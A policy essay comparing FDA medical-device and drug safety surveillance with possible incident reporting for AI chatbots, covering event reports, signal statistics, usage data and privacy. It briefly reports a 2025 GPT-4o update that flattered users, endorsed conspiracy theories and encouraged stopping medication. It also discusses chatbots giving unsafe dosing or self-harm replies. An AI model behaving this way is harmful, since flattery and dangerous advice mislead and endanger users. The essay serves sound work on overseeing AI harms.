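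The same problem affects predictive software. As Babic and colleagues point out, a device that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease has not necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five such patients should turn out to be healthy. If it gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 are ill, something is wrong with it, but no report about a single patient could reveal this.

Babic and colleagues would therefore add regular updates to the event reports. Every three months, manufacturers would tell the FDA about any significant changes to a device's training data and any substantial changes in the conditions of its use. Manufacturers would also check whether the device treats similar patients alike and works equally well for different groups. Babic and colleagues concede that patients can change without the manufacturer knowing, so it would not report the change. They also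 complain that nobody can compare two products' safety without knowing how often people use each, but they do not propose that manufacturers supply those figures.

They also want independent investigators to examine deaths and serious injuries before companies file reports. This would help establish causes, but few investigators could finish within 30 days, and warnings that depend on their findings may come too late. They take a cheaper idea from the legal scholar Sara Gerke, which is to put labels on devices like those on food. A clinic in California could then learn from the label that the manufacturer had tested a device only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York.

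### The FDA's draft guidance

To address drift, the FDA relies on manufacturers to monitor their devices. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which advises companies on applying to sell AI devices. In Section XI, on performance after release, the FDA explains that tests before sale may not control every risk, because patient populations, disease patterns and input data change. Staff may overlook a decline in performance if the device runs with little human involvement, or if it makes a prediction and a different doctor sees the patient later.

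In a monitoring plan, the manufacturer describes how it will measure performance and watch for likely causes of decline. These include changes in patients and data, corrupted records, and changes in who uses the device or how. The manufacturer also explains how it will release fixes and tell users what it has found. For the scan reader, it might compare a sample of readings with biopsy results each month and warn hospitals if the software found fewer than 85% of cancers.

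Whether a company needs a plan depends on how the device reaches the market.

| Route to market | Type of device | Is a monitoring plan needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Generally not, unless the FDA has made it a requirement for that type of device |
| De Novo request | A new type, with low to moderate risk | Possibly, as a "special control", which is a requirement for every device of that type |
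| Premarket approval | High risk | Possibly, as a condition of approval |

Premarket approval hardly matters here, because only two of the 882 AI devices that the FDA had listed at the time of Babic and colleagues' study went through it. Special controls could matter much more, because if the FDA requires monitoring when it authorises the first device of a new type, later devices of that type must meet the same requirement, even if they need only 510(k) clearance.

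The draft is not binding. The FDA notes that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required, and companies may meet the law in other ways. Part 803 still applies, so even a manufacturer with an excellent monitoring plan must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Companies would show the FDA their monitoring plans and tell users about the findings, but Section XI does not recommend routinely sending the results to the agency. The draft is therefore a precedent for requiring companies to monitor their own products, but not for requiring them to share usage data with a regulator.

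The FDA has been slow to finish its 2025 draft guidance on AI. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if resources allowed. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made it a top priority for the following 12 months, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

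### How much monitoring, and who pays

Meanwhile the FDA has twice asked for comments on AI devices, though neither request creates any new duty. In September 2025 it asked how to measure the devices' performance in real use and what should trigger a response when performance declines. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

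Industry worries most about the burden of regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. The Chamber has an obvious interest, since it represents companies that would pay to comply, but the burden is real. Checking an AI scan reader against later diagnoses takes staff time and requires hospitals to share their records. The Chamber does not reject risk-based rules, and it supports the FDA's idea of judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

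*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the market-oriented think tank Paragon Health Institute, offers a cheaper plan. It would reserve extra monitoring for devices that pose at least a medium risk of harm and are unpredictable, meaning that they can give different answers to the same input. Devices that adapt as they receive new data would periodically repeat the tests they passed before going on sale, less often if they stayed stable. For devices whose design makes them unpredictable, such as many that use generative AI, hospitals would pool anonymised results in a registry, which would alert the FDA and the manufacturer to bad trends.

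Concentrating on risky devices makes sense, but Paragon Health Institute's definition seems to exclude the scan reader, which always gives the same answer to the same scan. Its performance gets worse because the scans have changed, so it would still score 90% on its original test. Paragon does allow for further tests with hospitals' own data, which could reveal the problem, as could a registry that covered such devices.

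The registry would be voluntary. Paragon Health Institute expects manufacturers to join because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations, but the same fears could keep them away, since the registry would also document their failures. Making monitoring compulsory would be difficult too. Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a device after its release, but the agency says that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

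### What counts as a malfunction in a chatbot

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Intended use is also a standard for judging failure, because Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A glucose monitor that gives a wrong reading has plainly malfunctioned, but a general-purpose chatbot has no approved use against which to judge it. If the chatbot tells a parent to give a child an adult dose of paracetamol, the developer can reply that it never offered the chatbot as a source of medical advice.

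This objection is serious, but it applies to only part of the device system. For deaths and serious injuries, a manufacturer must report if the device may have caused or contributed to the harm. An AI law could use that test without deciding what the chatbot was for, and Europe's definition of a serious incident already uses a similar one. The duty to report malfunctions that hurt nobody does not carry over to AI. That is a large loss, since malfunctions make up 91% of the AI device reports that Babic and colleagues examined, and this duty was the precedent for compelling companies to report near misses.

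Lawmakers could instead require developers to publish what their models should and should not do, and to report serious departures from this. But a developer could reduce its reporting duties by promising less. A device maker has less room to do this, because it can't sell a product for a medical use without claiming that use.

Alternatively, the duty could fall on companies that sell a general-purpose model for a particular job. A company that markets a chatbot for calculating children's doses has declared an intended use, and may already be selling a medical device. This approach would not cover cases where a parent asks an ordinary assistant about a dose, which are probably more common.

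Monitoring for gradual decline may transfer more easily to AI. A device maker often cannot see what happens in hospitals, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep the conversations. Each month it could have pharmacists check a sample of answers about children's medicines, and so discover a fall in accuracy that no parent would have noticed. The company still wouldn't know whether any child had taken the wrong dose. Because people use chatbots for almost everything, the company or a regulator would also have to decide in advance which uses to check.

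## Medicines: how side-effect reports are analysed, and whether AI can be tracked the same way

Pharmacovigilance is the detection and assessment of harms from medicines after they go on sale. The US FDA collects reports of suspected side effects, compares them with figures on how many people take each drug, and searches health records for harms that nobody reported. NASA's confidential aviation reporting scheme and the FDA's device database both work without usage figures, so medicines are the main example for deciding whether an AI agency should have them.

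### From a suspected side effect to a new label

Suppose a patient's liver fails three weeks after starting a new migraine drug. The doctor may tell the FDA or the manufacturer but doesn't have to, since American law requires doctors to report only certain events after vaccination. Under federal regulations, the manufacturer must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days of learning of an event that is serious and isn't on the drug's label. It sends other reports in periodic batches.

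This duty is a close precedent for making AI developers pass on the serious complaints they receive, which might otherwise never reach an agency.

The report then enters the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). FAERS is now part of the combined database that is also due to replace MAUDE, and the FDA publishes reports there as they arrive instead of every quarter.

During a new drug's first three years, FDA reviewers generally screen incoming reports every week, according to the agency's manual of best practices for its staff (FDA, 2024). They look for signals, which are patterns that suggest a possible link between the drug and a harm and call for investigation. For older drugs, they watch for selected events and run a statistical search of all the reports at least once a year.

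If several reports mention liver failure, reviewers define which symptoms and test results count as a case, then look for the cause of each one. They ask whether the liver recovered when the patient stopped the drug, whether it failed again when the patient restarted, and whether another illness or medicine could explain the failure. They may grade the link as probable, possible or unlikely, although the FDA says that nobody has validated any method for judging this.

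If the evidence is strong enough, the FDA can require a warning on the label, order the manufacturer to run a study, or let only specially trained doctors prescribe the drug. Sometimes the drug leaves the market, as the psoriasis treatment efalizumab did in 2009 after a few patients developed a brain infection called progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy. The infection is so rare that a few well-documented cases were strong evidence against the drug.

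Some additions to this system achieved little. In 2007 Congress required the FDA to summarise all the reports on each drug 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. The FDA found that the summaries largely duplicated its routine screening, and many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users. Congress dropped the requirement in 2016.

### A ratio of reports is not a rate of harm

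Analysts often begin a statistical search with the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares one product's reports with everyone else's:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Imagine an agency that collects reports about chatbots, including 200 about one invented product.

| | Reports of self-harm | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

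Self-harm accounts for 10% of the reports about this chatbot and 1% of the reports about the others, so the ratio is 10.

Now suppose a newspaper runs a story about the chatbot and self-harm, and 80 readers report cases from the past year that they had never thought to report. The chatbot now has 100 self-harm reports out of 280, or about 36%, and the ratio rises to about 36 even though the product has not changed.

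The ratio can also fall for reasons unrelated to the danger. If a billing error had brought in 1,800 complaints before the story appeared, the chatbot would have had 20 self-harm reports out of 2,000. The ratio would have been 1, and the signal would have disappeared. The FDA therefore tells its staff that an unusual ratio only suggests a hypothesis, and that a normal ratio does not rule out a danger.

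The formula uses only counts of reports, not numbers of users, so neither 10 nor 36 is a rate of harm. Suppose the other chatbots have 50 million users between them, which makes two self-harm reports per million users. The invented chatbot's original 20 reports give a ratio of 10 however many users it has. But with one million users, it would have ten times as many reports per million users as the others. With ten million it would have the same number, and with 100 million it would have a tenth as many.

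This is a strong argument for usage data, but usage data would not correct for the extra reports prompted by the newspaper story. With ten million users, those 80 reports raise the chatbot's rate from two per million to ten, even though no more people have been harmed. The agency would have to ask when each event happened, or find evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report.

The FDA makes a similar calculation for drugs, dividing reports by prescriptions. It estimates prescriptions from commercial databases built from sources such as pharmacy sales and insurance claims. Manufacturers must also state in their annual reports how much of each drug they have distributed. This requirement is a direct precedent for making AI developers disclose usage, though only as aggregate totals. The FDA does not treat the number of reports per prescription as a rate of harm either, because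 many side effects go unreported and the prescription figures are estimates.

A legal duty to disclose usage data would matter more for AI than for drugs, because pharmacies and insurers keep their own records of who takes which drugs, whereas only the developer can count how many conversations concern self-harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes what outsiders can learn without the developer's help. An analysis of a Reddit forum found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The analysis could not establish how common such use was, or whether GPT-4o caused the increase.

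### Sentinel and its nearest AI equivalent

The FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance claims, electronic health records and patient registries, so the FDA doesn't have to wait for reports. Outside organisations hold these records and make them available through a shared network. The FDA could count how many people took the migraine drug and how many of them later had liver failure, then compare them with similar patients who took something else. A newspaper story would have much less effect on these figures, since doctors and insurers record illnesses whether or not anyone blames a drug.

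Developers' conversation logs are the nearest equivalent for AI, and companies already search them. Sidhu and colleagues describe classifiers that check conversations as they happen and slower monitors that review the logs later. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations by topic so the company can see how people use its model Claude. An agency could ask for several kinds of information from such logs, at very different costs.

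| What the developer provides | What the agency could learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of users and conversations | Reports per user | Competitors learn the size of the business if the figures leak |
| Number of conversations on each topic | How often people discuss self-harm with the chatbot | Software has to classify sensitive conversations |
| Share of sampled answers that fail a safety check, by model version | How often the chatbot gives dangerous advice | Someone has to examine the answers, and the results expose the product's weaknesses |
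| Full conversations | What happened in a particular case | Officials read users' private conversations |

The figures in the first row would be enough to tell apart the three cases above, where the chatbot had 1 million, 10 million or 100 million users. Reporting them would have almost no effect on users' privacy. Companies may call the figures trade secrets, but drug makers already give the FDA their distribution figures, and an AI agency could keep the numbers confidential.

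Privacy is a much stronger objection to the lower rows. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users in a way that monitoring a model's training does not, and that the law on it lags behind the technology. Removing names may not be enough, because a conversation about someone's illness or marriage can still identify them. One possible compromise comes from drug law, which requires the FDA to find that side-effect reports and its active surveillance system cannot answer a question before it orders a manufacturer to run a new study. An AI agency could similarly be required to show that counts were not enough before it asked for conversations.

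Sentinel's health records show both that a patient took a drug and that the patient later fell ill. Even a full chat log doesn't record what happens to the user after the conversation ends. An agency could find out by matching chat accounts to hospital records, but this would be far more intrusive than collecting either alone.

Logs also don't cover models that people download and run on their own computers, and a developer could misreport what its logs contain. Ansari finds that most tools for governing AI in use rely on technology already in commercial operation, but work only if the company running the model cooperates. A duty to share usage data would need audits to check the data.

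### What advocates take from medicines

Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief by Neel Guha and colleagues, is one of the earlier proposals to apply this approach to AI. They doubt that disclosure rules, registration, licensing or audits will work as well as supporters hope, since each may miss the harm it targets or conflict with other goals. They favour adverse event reporting, along with independent audits under government oversight. Gailmard and colleagues give much the same reasons in their later paper, but this is not independent support because Lindsey Gailmard and Daniel Ho helped write both.

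Guha and colleagues borrow only part of drug regulation. They are wary of licensing, partly because costly approval can shut out small firms, as it has in pharmaceuticals. But FAERS depends on approval, which gives FDA reviewers clinical trials to consult and a label to change when a signal appears. An AI agency might have no trials to consult and no label to change.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a statistical method for finding out whether a product harms one group more than others. They compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but send 25% of its self-harm reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. They may simply report more readily, so the method allows for that:

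relative risk ≥ β / b

Here relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average user's, β is the group's over-representation in the reports, and b is the highest the group's readiness to report could be, as a multiple of the average. If teenagers are over-represented by a factor of 2.5 and report at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user, their risk is at least 2.5 / 1.25, or twice the average. If a school campaign had made them 2.5 times as ready to report, the same over-representation would be no evidence of extra risk.

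The test runs again after every report. Its thresholds limit the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group as over-represented, no matter how long the test runs or how many groups it checks. In the experiments, this limit was 10%.

Dai and colleagues first tried it on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. If the test had been running at the time, it would have flagged them between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Later research confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk. The result is impressive, but this was an easy case because the researchers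 already knew which side effect to look for.

The second trial used real mortgage applications to three large American lenders in 2019, but simulated the complaints. It aimed to find groups whose financially healthy members were unusually likely to be refused a loan. In most versions, the first group that the test flagged did face about 1.5 to 2 times the average risk. But when the applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, one version flagged groups whose risk was on average only 5% above normal. Some of the strictest versions raised no alarm even after 40,000 reports. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the test can establish that a group is over-represented among reports, but not that the reports reflect real harm.

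The method also requires an agency to know what share of users belongs to each group, but not the total number of users. The researchers estimated these shares for the vaccines from government figures. A chatbot company that doesn't ask its users for their age or race would have to start collecting that information or guess it from their conversations.

### How a chatbot differs from a drug

A drug's formula usually stays the same for years, but a developer can change an AI model overnight, and reports about the old version are then poor evidence about the new one. The FDA has a milder form of this problem with vaccines and other biological products, which can vary from batch to batch, so its reviewers sort reports by lot number when they suspect a manufacturing fault. AI reports could similarly include the model's version number. Users seldom know the version, just as patients often name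 a familiar brand when they took a generic copy, so the developer would have to add it from its logs.

Version numbers help less when a version lasts only days. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew it about a week later, after complaints spread on social media. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues point out that this fault seemed to affect everyone and led to funny or alarming posts. A fault that harmed only a few users could begin and end before an agency had enough reports to notice it.

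It is also hard to establish that a chatbot caused a particular harm. People who discuss self-harm with it may already be in danger, so a high rate of self-harm among them is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. Drug researchers have the same difficulty with antidepressants, because the people who take them are already ill. A duty to report can avoid this problem, because an adverse event does not have to be caused by the product. Investigators would still need to establish the cause. Unlike drug reviewers, they could send the same messages to the same version of the model a thousand times and count the dangerous replies. This would show how often the chatbot responds dangerously to those messages, but not whether a reply led the user to act on it.

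Wei and Heim raise a different difficulty, which is that people use general-purpose AI in so many fields that its harms vary widely in form, setting and victim. An agency could start with a short list of severe harms, but differences in how people use each system would still distort its reporting rates. Suppose that one chatbot's users mostly write code and another's mostly want company. The first will probably have fewer self-harm reports per user even if it responds worse to people in distress. To compare the two fairly, the agency would need the number of conversations about distress on each, not just the user counts that were enough in the simple example. It would also have to decide what to count. Drug reviewers can count patients, but Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a failure that recurs across many conversations is one incident or many.

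The FDA's definition of an adverse event includes overdoses, accidental or intentional, and harm from drug abuse. This is a good precedent for including misuse, such as crimes committed with a chatbot, in AI incident reporting. FDA reviewers also consult surveys, death records and calls to poison control centres, because people who abuse drugs often don't report what happened. These methods are a poor guide to detecting AI misuse, because the person who misuses a drug is usually the one who gets hurt. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters that cheat pensioners, the victims may never learn that AI was involved and the fraudster won't report it, so the developer's logs are a better place to look.

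Reporting is least suited to rare catastrophes. FAERS works because drugs usually harm patients one at a time, which gives the FDA a chance to act before many more people take them. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, the first report could come too late. Sometimes one early warning is enough. The FDA may inspect a factory after a single report that a contaminated medicine seriously harmed a patient, and an AI agency could likewise respond if a developer reported that its model had almost helped someone make a weapon. But this works only if a near miss comes first and somebody notices it. With new drugs, the FDA requires evidence of safety before they go on sale, so people who worry mainly about catastrophe have more reason to copy drug approval than FAERS.
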